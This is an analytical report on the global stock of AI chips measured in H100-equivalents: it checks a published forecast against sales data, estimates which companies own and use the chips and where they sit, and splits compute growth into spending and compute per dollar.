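Dean wrote *Compute Forecast* as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It estimated the world's stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected that it would grow 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million at the end of 2027. That rate combined yearly growth of 1.35-fold in chip efficiency and 1.65-fold in chip production, measured by silicon area. Dean expected shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit growth to that production rate.

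The forecast uses a slightly different unit, a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and counts only chips with at least about a quarter of an H100's performance. This excludes the H20 and TPU v5e, which together make up about 0.7 million of the 20.5 million H100e in the sales data, so the two series are close enough to compare.

| End of | Forecast (million H100e) | Epoch AI's sales data (million H100e) |
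|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| March 2025 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20.5 |
| 2026 | 40 | 47 to 53, projected from 2025 |
| 2027 | 100 | |

Dean's starting point for March 2025 was good, and the forecast for the stock at the end of that year was only about 12% too low. The growth forecast was further off. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold during 2025, but it tripled. New chips that year came to about 13.7 million H100e, compared with 11 million in the forecast, so the supply limits were looser than Dean expected. The year-end figure was closer than the growth rate because the forecast began 2025 with a larger stock than the actual one.

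The forecast's stock is larger because it counts more chips from 2023 and earlier. The two sources nearly match on new chips for 2024, with 5 million in the forecast and 5.2 million in the sales data, but their totals for the end of 2023 differ by a factor of 2.5. Part of the gap arises because the sales database leaves out some makers and years, but even the Nvidia series that includes older chips has only 1.7 million H100e at that date. Dean assumed that Nvidia supplied about 60% of the computing power made in 2023, while the sales data include no AMD, Amazon or Huawei chips for that year.

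The disagreement affects any estimate of growth since the H100's arrival. If the stock was 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, it grew about 2.3-fold a year over the next two years. If it was 1.6 million, it grew 3.6-fold a year, or about 3.3-fold if Nvidia's chips from before 2022 are added to the 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty about recent growth comes from poor counts of the small, older stock, and it will shrink as those chips become a smaller part of the total.

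The forecast again looks too low for 2026, by about 7 to 13 million H100e. Reaching its figure of 100 million by the end of 2027 would now take less growth than Dean projected. The industry would have to add about twice as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026 if it starts 2027 with 47 million H100e, or about 1.4 times as much if it starts with 53 million.

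## Who owns the chips and who uses them

Oracle's largest data-centre project of 2025 is in Abilene, Texas, on a campus of OpenAI's Stargate programme. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips there, Crusoe and Blue Owl own some or all of the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. The campus held about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. These chips would be counted under Oracle in a list by owner, under OpenAI in a list by user, and under the United States in a list by location.

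In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip's owner is the company that controls it, so chips that a developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. The rule is informal. For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI credits all its chips to xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX.

### Assigning chips to owners

The owners of custom chips are simple to identify, and Epoch AI assigns every TPU delivered through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Nvidia has many customers and doesn't publish how much each one buys, so Epoch AI has to estimate each customer's share of its sales.

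Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's repeated statements that large cloud providers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It takes these providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and counts Meta in addition. It divides the revenue among these companies using outside analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, about twice Meta's share, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000.

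Epoch AI then checks its split of Nvidia's data-centre revenue against each company's capex. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It puts the other companies' 2025 shares at 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

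Large customers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and a discount of 5% to 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Nvidia shipped about 9 million H100e in 2025, so Microsoft's share was roughly 9 million × 0.21 × 1.04, or 2 million.

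The shares are the weakest input because the analysts' estimates date from 2024 and January 2025, and Nvidia shipped most of the current stock after that. An error of two percentage points in one company's 2025 share would change the estimate of its fleet by about 180,000 H100e.

Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave's chip stock from the power capacity the company reports, so it doesn't need a revenue share. CoreWeave had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converts the added 490 megawatts into chips using Nvidia's sales mix, which gives 781,000 H100e in service, and adds chips still waiting for power to reach 852,000. At typical rental prices, the chips in service would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

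### The largest fleets

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Some of the rise may come from missing data, because the sales database leaves out Google's older TPUs. Adding them raises the early-2024 share to about 66% with the lowest estimate of Google's fleet at the time. With the highest estimate, the share is about 75%, so there is no increase.

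| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 |
| Microsoft | about 3.1 | |
| Meta | 2.31 | 1.87–2.84 |
| Amazon | about 2.3 | |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1.1 | |
| Oracle | about 1.0 | |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 |
| xAI | 0.55 | |

The rows with intervals show Epoch AI's medians. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rougher. They come from multiplying Nvidia's shipments by each company's share, as in the example above, then adding AMD's and Amazon's chips. The same method gives 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips for Google, which matches Epoch AI's median, and 1.75 million for Meta, compared with Epoch AI's median of 1.84 million. The three rough figures add up to 6.4 million, but a 71% share for the five hyperscalers implies about 7 million for these three companies, so the rough figures are probably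 a little low.

Two companies' intervals can overlap without putting their order in doubt. If Nvidia shipped more chips than Epoch AI estimates, most of its customers own more than the table shows, and the ranking stays the same. CoreWeave's interval is narrow because the simulation treats the reported megawatts as exact, though it varies the chip mix, the installation delay and the power per chip.

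The companies' own 2026 disclosures cover only parts of these fleets. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips come to about 0.94 million H100e, or 40% of the total in its row. Alphabet, Google's parent, says about half of its machine-learning computing served Google Cloud in 2025 and expects slightly more than half to do so in 2026. CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with about 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, twice what it had a year earlier. An older Meta target provides a check on the method. In January 2024, Meta said it was aiming for the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of that year, and Epoch AI's estimate for that date is 500,000 to 800,000.

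The owners missing from the table together have roughly 3.5 million H100e. They include dozens of smaller cloud firms and the "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the United States promote, which made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

Anthropic now buys some TPUs directly from Broadcom, so counting every TPU as Google's no longer works for 2026. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW for Anthropic in 2026. That is about 600,000 TPU v7s, or 1.4 million H100e, which is more than Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025.

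### From OpenAI's gigawatts to H100-equivalents

OpenAI has disclosed that its rented chips drew 0.2 GW in late 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts each year's addition separately, because newer chips do more per watt. It assumes that OpenAI's cloud suppliers installed the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier, and that they kept the older chips running.

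The calculation below uses rounded mixes, at 350 H100e per megawatt for A100s, 690 for H100s and H200s, and 1,210 for Blackwells.

| Period | Power added | Chips, by share of the power | H100e added | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | 200 MW | half A100, half H100 | 104,000 | 104,000 |
| 2024 | 400 MW | nearly all H100 and H200 | 276,000 | 380,000 |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | 30% H100 and H200, 70% Blackwell | 1.37 million | 1.75 million |

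Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million for the same dates, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the last. Electrical power roughly tripled each year, while computing power grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, as Blackwell chips arrived.

Much of the uncertainty comes from what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance it meant IT power, the draw of the computing equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings, including cooling, the total for 2025 falls to just over 1 million H100e. Rounding matters more for the early years. The 0.2 GW figure could have been rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, so even if every other assumption is right, OpenAI's average growth over the two years was between 3.7-fold and 4.8-fold a year.

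OpenAI's cloud spending, reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, gives a separate estimate of its computing capacity. Dividing the spending rate at each year-end by the rental price of an H100e gives 506,000 H100e for 2024 and 1.64 million for 2025. The 2025 figure agrees well with the power method's, but the 2024 figure is about 30% higher, so the estimated growth in 2025 is 3.2-fold rather than 4.5-fold.

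Whether OpenAI outgrew the rest of the industry depends on which estimate is used. The world's delivered stock tripled in 2025, and the stock in service grew about 3.3-fold if installation takes three months. OpenAI's share of working chips rose from 8% to 11% during the year by the power estimate, but stayed at about 10% by the spending estimate. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity at each year-end, while the spending method requires guessing how fast spending rose within each year. The tripling of OpenAI's power capacity also suggests that its computing capacity grew well over threefold, since the chips added in 2025 were more efficient than the old ones.

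### How much of the world's stock AI developers use

About 16 million H100e had reached customers by September 2025, and most of these would have been running by the end of the year. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for five developers with that total.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Million H100e in use | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
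| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together they used a little under 40%. The shares depend on how long chips sit before they are installed. With a delay of two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. The rest was probably used by recommendation systems for advertising and social media, smaller AI developers, and models for images, biology and robotics.

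The DeepMind figure rests on the most guesswork. Epoch AI takes the 4.98 million H100e that Google owns and assumes 69% of them were running. It assigns DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, 35% of the half that serves Google Cloud and 57% of the half that Google uses itself:

4.98 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million

Alphabet disclosed the even split, but the 35% and 57% are judgements based on indirect evidence. Meta's figure is similarly uncertain because the company divides its chips between its recommendation systems and its AI laboratory and doesn't publish how many go to each.

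The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 865 H100e per megawatt, a lower rate than it uses for OpenAI because roughly half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 chips. The memo gives Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the difference. The two Amazon campuses built for Anthropic probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100e by themselves, which supports the memo's figure.

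These estimates mostly exclude the chips that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models in a similar way, but Anthropic pays for that computing, so Epoch AI already counts it.

### Compute spending to late 2026

The best evidence for 2026 is company spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian report that draws on CNBC, says that Anthropic's costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. This implies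 an increase from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion, with more than half of the 2026 total spent in the third quarter. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 will be $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman.

Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity. Rental prices per H100e usually fall, so capacity grows faster than spending, as it did for OpenAI in 2025. But in the first months of 2026, the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30%. Anthropic also ran short of reserved capacity and bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. The number of chips it uses has therefore probably grown less than its spending suggests.

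Contracts are an even poorer guide. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, but only about $70 billion is due within twelve months.

### The limit on outgrowing the world

A developer's share of the world's stock changes each year by a simple ratio:

new share = old share × (developer's growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)

A developer whose computing power grows faster than the world's total takes a larger share of it every year, and that share can't pass 100%. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% after five.

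Growth in the world's stock has since slowed to about 2.6-fold a year, so the two companies would run out of chips sooner if their use kept growing fourfold a year. They used about 18% of working chips at the end of 2025. At that rate they would use 28% at the end of 2026, 43% a year later and 67% at the end of 2028, and by the end of 2029 they would need more chips than existed. Their growth has to slow towards the world's rate before then, unless their demand makes the world's stock grow faster.

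A company can also increase its share of the chips in use by taking over chips that another company was using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from xAI, which remained the owner. The deal raised Anthropic's computing power by up to a quarter of its level at the end of 2025 without adding to the world's stock of chips.

The same limit applies to the hyperscalers, who already hold 71% of the world's fleet. Even if their share rose to 100%, their combined fleet would have grown by a factor only 1.4 times the world's, however many years that took.

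### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. These figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, combine customs records with estimates of domestic production. Customs records are useful because American buyers import nearly all their AI chips (Understanding AI, *19 charts that explain the state of AI*). But the trade categories also include other large computers, so researchers have to estimate AI chips' share of the trade.

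The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's yearly figures, gives 60% to 63% for 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. Weighting those percentages by the computing power delivered in each period gives 72% overall, consistent with the published total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an older count of known clusters, put the United States at about 75% and China at 15%, but it covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

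The 72% located in the United States and the 71% owned by the hyperscalers are nearly equal by coincidence. At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, all American, owned about 78% of the world's computing power. Customs figures imply that about 69% was in the United States, so American companies must have kept at least 9% of the world's stock, close to 2 million H100e, in other countries.

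China's share also depends on how the chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's total at just over 5% at the end of 2025, half the customs-based share. Officially purchased Nvidia chips account for about 400,000 H100e of this, and Huawei's chips for most of the rest. The count excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls.

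Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It bases this on cases in which traders diverted shipments and on signs of resale inside China, and the same chips can appear in both. The next table adds the smuggled chips to the official count.

| Basis, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of the world's stock |
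|---|---|---|
| Official purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.1 | 5% |
| With smuggled chips, low estimate | 1.4 | 7% |
| With smuggled chips, median | 1.8 | 9% |
| With smuggled chips, high estimate | 2.7 | 13% |

The median brings the ownership figure close to the customs figure of about 10%, and the remaining difference could be due to timing, since the customs data run to June 2026. Customs records can include some smuggled goods. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

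If smuggling exceeded the median estimate, China's share would rise but the world total would not change, because Nvidia's sales already include those chips. The additional chips would come from smaller cloud companies and server makers elsewhere in Asia. Even at the top of the range, China would have less than a fifth of the computing power in the United States.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which American rules still allowed in early 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes these and estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A separate ChinaTalk calculation, based on what Chinese models need for training and use, gave nearly the same number. ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude, largely because nobody outside the cloud companies knows how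 much Chinese customers rent abroad. Epoch AI counts the rented chips under the cloud companies that own them, and the customs estimate counts them in the countries where they are located.

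## How much of the growth was spending and how much was compute per dollar

Buyers spent about 14 times as much on Nvidia's data-centre computing hardware in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, as in fiscal 2023. The computing power Nvidia shipped per year grew about 31-fold over the same period, so each dollar bought about 2.2 times as much computing power. Most of that improvement came in the last of the three years.

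### Splitting the growth into two factors

The calculation starts from an identity:

computing power bought = chip spending × compute per dollar

Compute per dollar is the number of H100e that a dollar of chip spending buys. The two growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

ln(growth in computing power) = ln(growth in spending) + ln(growth in compute per dollar)

Spending's share of the growth in computing power is the logarithm of the growth factor for spending divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. If buyers double their spending and each dollar buys twice as much computing power, the total grows fourfold and each factor accounts for half of the growth.

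Nvidia is the only maker with both reported revenue and shipment estimates back to 2022. The table compares its Compute revenue with the H100e in Epoch AI's quarterly shipment estimates. To match Nvidia's fiscal year, January counts as a third of its calendar quarter. The January 2026 figure is an estimate based on the previous quarter's monthly rate.

| Fiscal year | Compute revenue | H100e shipped | Revenue per H100e |
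|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (mostly calendar 2022) | $11.3 billion | 0.30 million | $37,700 |
| 2024 | $38.9 billion | 1.26 million | $31,000 |
| 2025 | $102.3 billion | 3.70 million | $27,600 |
| 2026 | $162 billion | 9.35 million | $17,400 |

From fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025, roughly calendar 2022 to 2024, the steps are:

- Computing power: 3.70 ÷ 0.30 = 12.3-fold, and ln 12.3 = 2.51
- Spending: 102.3 ÷ 11.3 = 9.05-fold, and ln 9.05 = 2.20
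- Compute per dollar: 12.3 ÷ 9.05 = 1.36-fold, and ln 1.36 = 0.31
- Spending's share: 2.20 ÷ 2.51 = 88%

The same steps give a very different answer for the latest full year.

| Fiscal years | Computing power | Spending | Compute per dollar | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 12.3-fold | 9.05-fold | 1.36-fold | 88% |
| 2025 to 2026 | 2.53-fold | 1.59-fold | 1.59-fold | 50% |
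| 2023 to 2026 | 31-fold | 14.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 77% |

Compute per dollar is less well measured than spending, because any error in the chip prices that Epoch AI assumes directly affects it. Nvidia's count of Blackwell GPUs through October 2025 was about 18% above Epoch AI's. Raising every Blackwell shipment by 18% increases the growth in fiscal 2026 to 2.8-fold and lowers the share due to spending to about 45%.

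Including other makers' chips barely changes the result. For an analysis of price and performance, Epoch AI estimated quarterly spending on 24 chip models from 2023 to 2025. In constant 2025 dollars, spending rose 1.63-fold, from $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025. The computing power of those chips rose 2.75-fold, from about 5.0 million H100e to 13.7 million, so spending accounts for 48% of the growth in computing power.

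### What one H100-equivalent costs

A chip's price per H100e is its price divided by its H100e ratio. Most of the prices below come from Epoch AI's sales database, and the H100 prices come from its price-performance analysis.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| H100, 2023 | $30,000 | 1.00 | $30,000 |
| H100, 2025 | $26,000 | 1.00 | $26,000 |
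| H20 (for China) | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

Nvidia's price per H100e fell by more than 60% from the A100 to the B200. Most of the drop came from new chip generations, as the H100 itself became only 13% cheaper in two years. Compute per dollar therefore grew in bursts. Across all makers, Epoch AI finds that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when buyers mostly bought H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell.

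The B300 is an exception because it costs about 16% more than the B200 but counts as the same number of H100e. Buyers pay the extra for features that H100e doesn't measure.

Chinese buyers paid by far the most per unit of compute. The H20 cost $80,000 per H100-equivalent of arithmetic, more than five times as much as the B200, although the H20's memory made it more useful than that price suggests. Huawei's 910C was priced close to the H100, which had been on sale since 2022.

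### Better chips or more in-house chips

Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, TPUs and Trainium, provide the cheapest computing power in the table. Average compute per dollar could therefore rise without any chip improving, if a larger share of spending went to them. The next table separates these in-house chips from the rest, using Epoch AI's constant-dollar spending figures. The in-house figure for late 2025 is partly inferred from Google's total computing power in that quarter.

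| Maker | Spending, 2024 | Price per H100e, 2024 | Spending, 2025 | Price per H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $97 billion | $29,300 | $155 billion | $17,300 |
| Google and Amazon (in-house) | $9.5 billion | $10,200 | $18 billion | $5,100 |
| AMD, Huawei and Cambricon | $13.5 billion | $18,400 | $23 billion | $18,300 |
| All | $120 billion | $24,100 | $196 billion | $14,200 |

In-house chips rose from 7.9% of spending to 9.3%. If each group's price per H100e had stayed at its 2024 level, that shift would have raised average compute per dollar by only 2% to 3%. The actual increase was about 69%. Nearly all of it came from better chips within each group, as Blackwell replaced Hopper at Nvidia and the TPU v6e and v7 replaced the v5e and v5p at Google.

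The H20's shrinking share of the mix was at least as important. It fell from 12% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2024 to 4% in 2025 because the United States blocked the chip's export in April 2025. Without the H20 in either year, Nvidia's compute per dollar would have risen 1.60-fold instead of 1.69-fold.

The move to in-house chips may matter more in 2026. At the price of a TPU v7, Broadcom's third-quarter shipments would have cost $9.6 billion, about 11% of what buyers spent on Nvidia's chips and TPUs combined, up from about 8% a year earlier. The database's prices for in-house chips reflect what the designer pays its suppliers, but Epoch AI plans to adjust TPU costs for the price that outside customers such as Anthropic pay.

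### Production cost instead of price

TPUs look cheap largely because Google pays Broadcom a smaller margin than Nvidia charges its customers. A B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which comes to about $2,500 per H100e. The manufacturing costs in Epoch AI's TPU model work out to about $1,900 per H100e for a v6e and $2,200 for a v7. Per H100e, a B200 costs 3.3 times as much as a v6e to buy but only 1.3 times as much to make. Broadcom's margin is about 60%, while Nvidia's is around 80% on the chip and nearer 75% across all its products.

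Nvidia's margin affects the split between spending and compute per dollar only when it changes, because at a constant margin price and cost change by the same factor. The margin seems to have fallen between generations. SemiAnalysis put the gross margin on the H100 above 85%, so at a price of $25,000 the chip cost less than $3,750 to make. From the H100 to the B200, production cost per H100e therefore fell by a factor of 1.5 at most, while the price per H100e fell by a factor of 1.7.

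The difference is larger across the whole industry. Epoch AI multiplied the cost of each chip's components by its production volume and found that makers spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Spending rose 2.36-fold, while the computing power sold rose 2.75-fold. On this basis, spending accounts for 85% of the growth in 2025, up from 48%, and a dollar of components yielded only about 16% more computing power than the year before.

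High-bandwidth memory accounts for much of this. Memory spending rose by roughly $20 billion, two-thirds of the total increase, and its share of component costs grew from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The B300's extra 100 gigabytes cost Nvidia about $1,500 per chip but do not raise its H100e rating.

Some of the gap may be due to timing, since makers produce chips some months before they deliver them. Even so, the industry's cost of production seems to have fallen much less in 2025 than the price its customers paid. Buyers got about 1.7 times as much computing power per dollar that year, but part of the gain came from a smaller mark-up, which makers can't keep shrinking indefinitely.

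### Inflation, networking and buildings

Correcting for inflation makes little difference. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 with the correction and 45% without it. The correction lowers spending's share of the 2025 growth from 51% to 48%.

Including networking changes the split somewhat more. Nvidia's total data-centre revenue grew 1.68-fold in fiscal 2026, while Compute revenue alone grew 1.59-fold. Including networking therefore raises spending's share of that year's growth from 50% to 56%. For fiscal 2023 to 2025, it lowers the share from 88% to 81%, but that comparison depends on Epoch AI's assumption that networking made up a quarter of 2022 revenue.

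Chips are also a minority of a data centre's cost. On Epoch AI's estimates, the five hyperscalers bought about 60% of Nvidia's chips in 2025. Including their in-house chips, they spent around $110 billion on chips, about a quarter of their capex that year. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), about 75% of hyperscaler capex is tied directly to AI. If that was already true in 2025, chips made up about a third of the AI spending, and the rest went to servers, networks, buildings and power equipment.

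Measuring spending by capex therefore tests whether the other two-thirds grew at a different rate. Capex rose 1.73-fold in 2025, which would account for 54% of the growth in computing power. This check is rough because capex includes ordinary cloud equipment, as well as buildings that will hold chips in later years.

Data on single sites are harder to use. Epoch AI gives the Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle about 700,000 H100e and $35 billion in capital costs, or $50,000 per H100e. The Trainium2 chips cost Amazon about $6,000 per H100e, so the rest of the site would have to cost more than seven times as much as the chips. The $35 billion is close to what a site of that size would cost with Nvidia hardware, so it may not reflect Amazon's cheaper chips.

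### Other measures of computing power

Replacing 8-bit operations with 16-bit ones has almost no effect, since it rarely changes a chip's H100-equivalent.

The choice of measure matters more for 4-bit work. Epoch AI's price-performance analysis uses Total Processing Performance instead of the H100e. This is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A standalone B200 scores the same at 8 bits (4,500 × 8) as at 4 bits (9,000 × 4), but a B300 scores highest at 4 bits (13,500 × 4), 50% above the B200. On this measure, compute per dollar rose 91% in 2025, and spending accounts for only 43% of the growth.

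Spending could account for anywhere from about 40% to 70% of the growth in Nvidia's memory capacity in 2025. The range is wide because Nvidia has never said how many of its Hopper chips were H200s. At Epoch AI's 2024 price, $1,000 bought about 2.9 gigabytes of memory on an H100 or 5.0 gigabytes on an H200. The Blackwells sold in 2025 averaged about 6 gigabytes per $1,000. Memory per dollar therefore rose 2.1-fold if the earlier buyers mostly got H100s and 1.2-fold if they mostly got H200s.

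Epoch AI also has an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, which takes account of memory, memory speed and the links between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index, one GB300 (a B300 in a complete rack system) equals eight H200s. A GB300 costs about 1.65 times as much as an H200, so a dollar buys nearly five times the capacity for agent work, compared with about 1.5 times the 8-bit operations. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while Nvidia's Compute revenue roughly doubled. Spending therefore accounts for about 60% of the increase in agent capacity added. Measured in 8-bit operations, the additions only about doubled, so spending accounts for almost all of the increase.

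### Slower gains and dearer memory in 2026

The 50% share is for fiscal 2026, when Blackwell replaced Hopper. The following year had no such replacement until Rubin. Nvidia's Compute revenue was about $269 billion from November 2025 to October 2026. It was about $143.5 billion in the previous twelve months, including the quarter to January 2025, calculated from figures that VoxBooster quotes from Nvidia's results. Spending therefore grew 1.88-fold.

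Compute per dollar grew much less than spending. In the earlier period, Nvidia's customers paid about $19,000 per H100e on average. A B300 costs $17,000 per H100e, and the mix of chips Nvidia sold at the end of 2025 cost about $16,300. If 2026 buyers paid prices in that range, compute per dollar rose by 12% to 17%, and spending accounted for 80% to 85% of the growth. This estimate leaves out Rubin, which brought in only $20 billion of the revenue, so it probably understates the gain slightly.

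Higher memory prices caused little of this slowdown, at least as measured by what buyers paid. Nvidia is absorbing the extra cost until its new prices take effect in early 2027. It expects its gross margin to fall, which implies that its costs rise from 25 cents per dollar of revenue to about 28.5 cents, or by 13%. Raising prices by 13% would restore the old margin and take a B300 from about $17,000 to $19,200 per H100e, more than the average Nvidia customer paid in the year to October 2025.

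Smaller buyers may already be paying more. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that, according to the stockbroker Jefferies, the three remaining memory suppliers have unprecedented pricing power. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago. But the available data would probably miss a price rise for any buyer, because Epoch AI's analysis ends in 2025 and holds every chip's price constant except the H100's.

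### Comparison with published trends

Published growth rates for other groups of chips can be split in the same way.

| What grew | Computing power, per year | Spending, per year | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs for frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 78% |
| Nvidia's shipments, fiscal 2023 to 2026 | 3.1-fold | 2.4-fold | 77% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, to 2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 69% |
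| New AI chips of all makers, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 57% |

The first and last rows use rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The supercomputer row converts two Epoch AI doubling times, 9 months for performance and 13 months for acquisition cost, so spending's share of the growth is 9 ÷ 13.

In every row, spending accounts for more than half of the growth. The last row is the least certain, because its spending figure comes from dividing 2.5 by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in performance per dollar. The 2.5 is based on 8-bit operations since 2024, while the 1.49 is based on bit-weighted operations since 2023.

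Capex provides an independent check on that row. Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers' cash capex has grown about 70% a year since 2023. Multiplying 1.70 by the 1.49 yearly growth factor for compute per dollar gives 2.53, almost exactly the published growth. But much of the capex isn't for chips, so the match is weaker evidence than its closeness suggests.

The yearly gain of 49% is close to the long-run rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, which is also about 49% a year over nine years. The flat period in 2023 and the jump in 2025 look like variations around a fairly steady trend rather than signs of permanently faster growth in compute per dollar.

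### How long spending can keep rising

Hyperscaler capex gives a misleading picture of AI spending before 2024. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the investment company, gives these totals:

| Year | Hyperscaler capex |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion |

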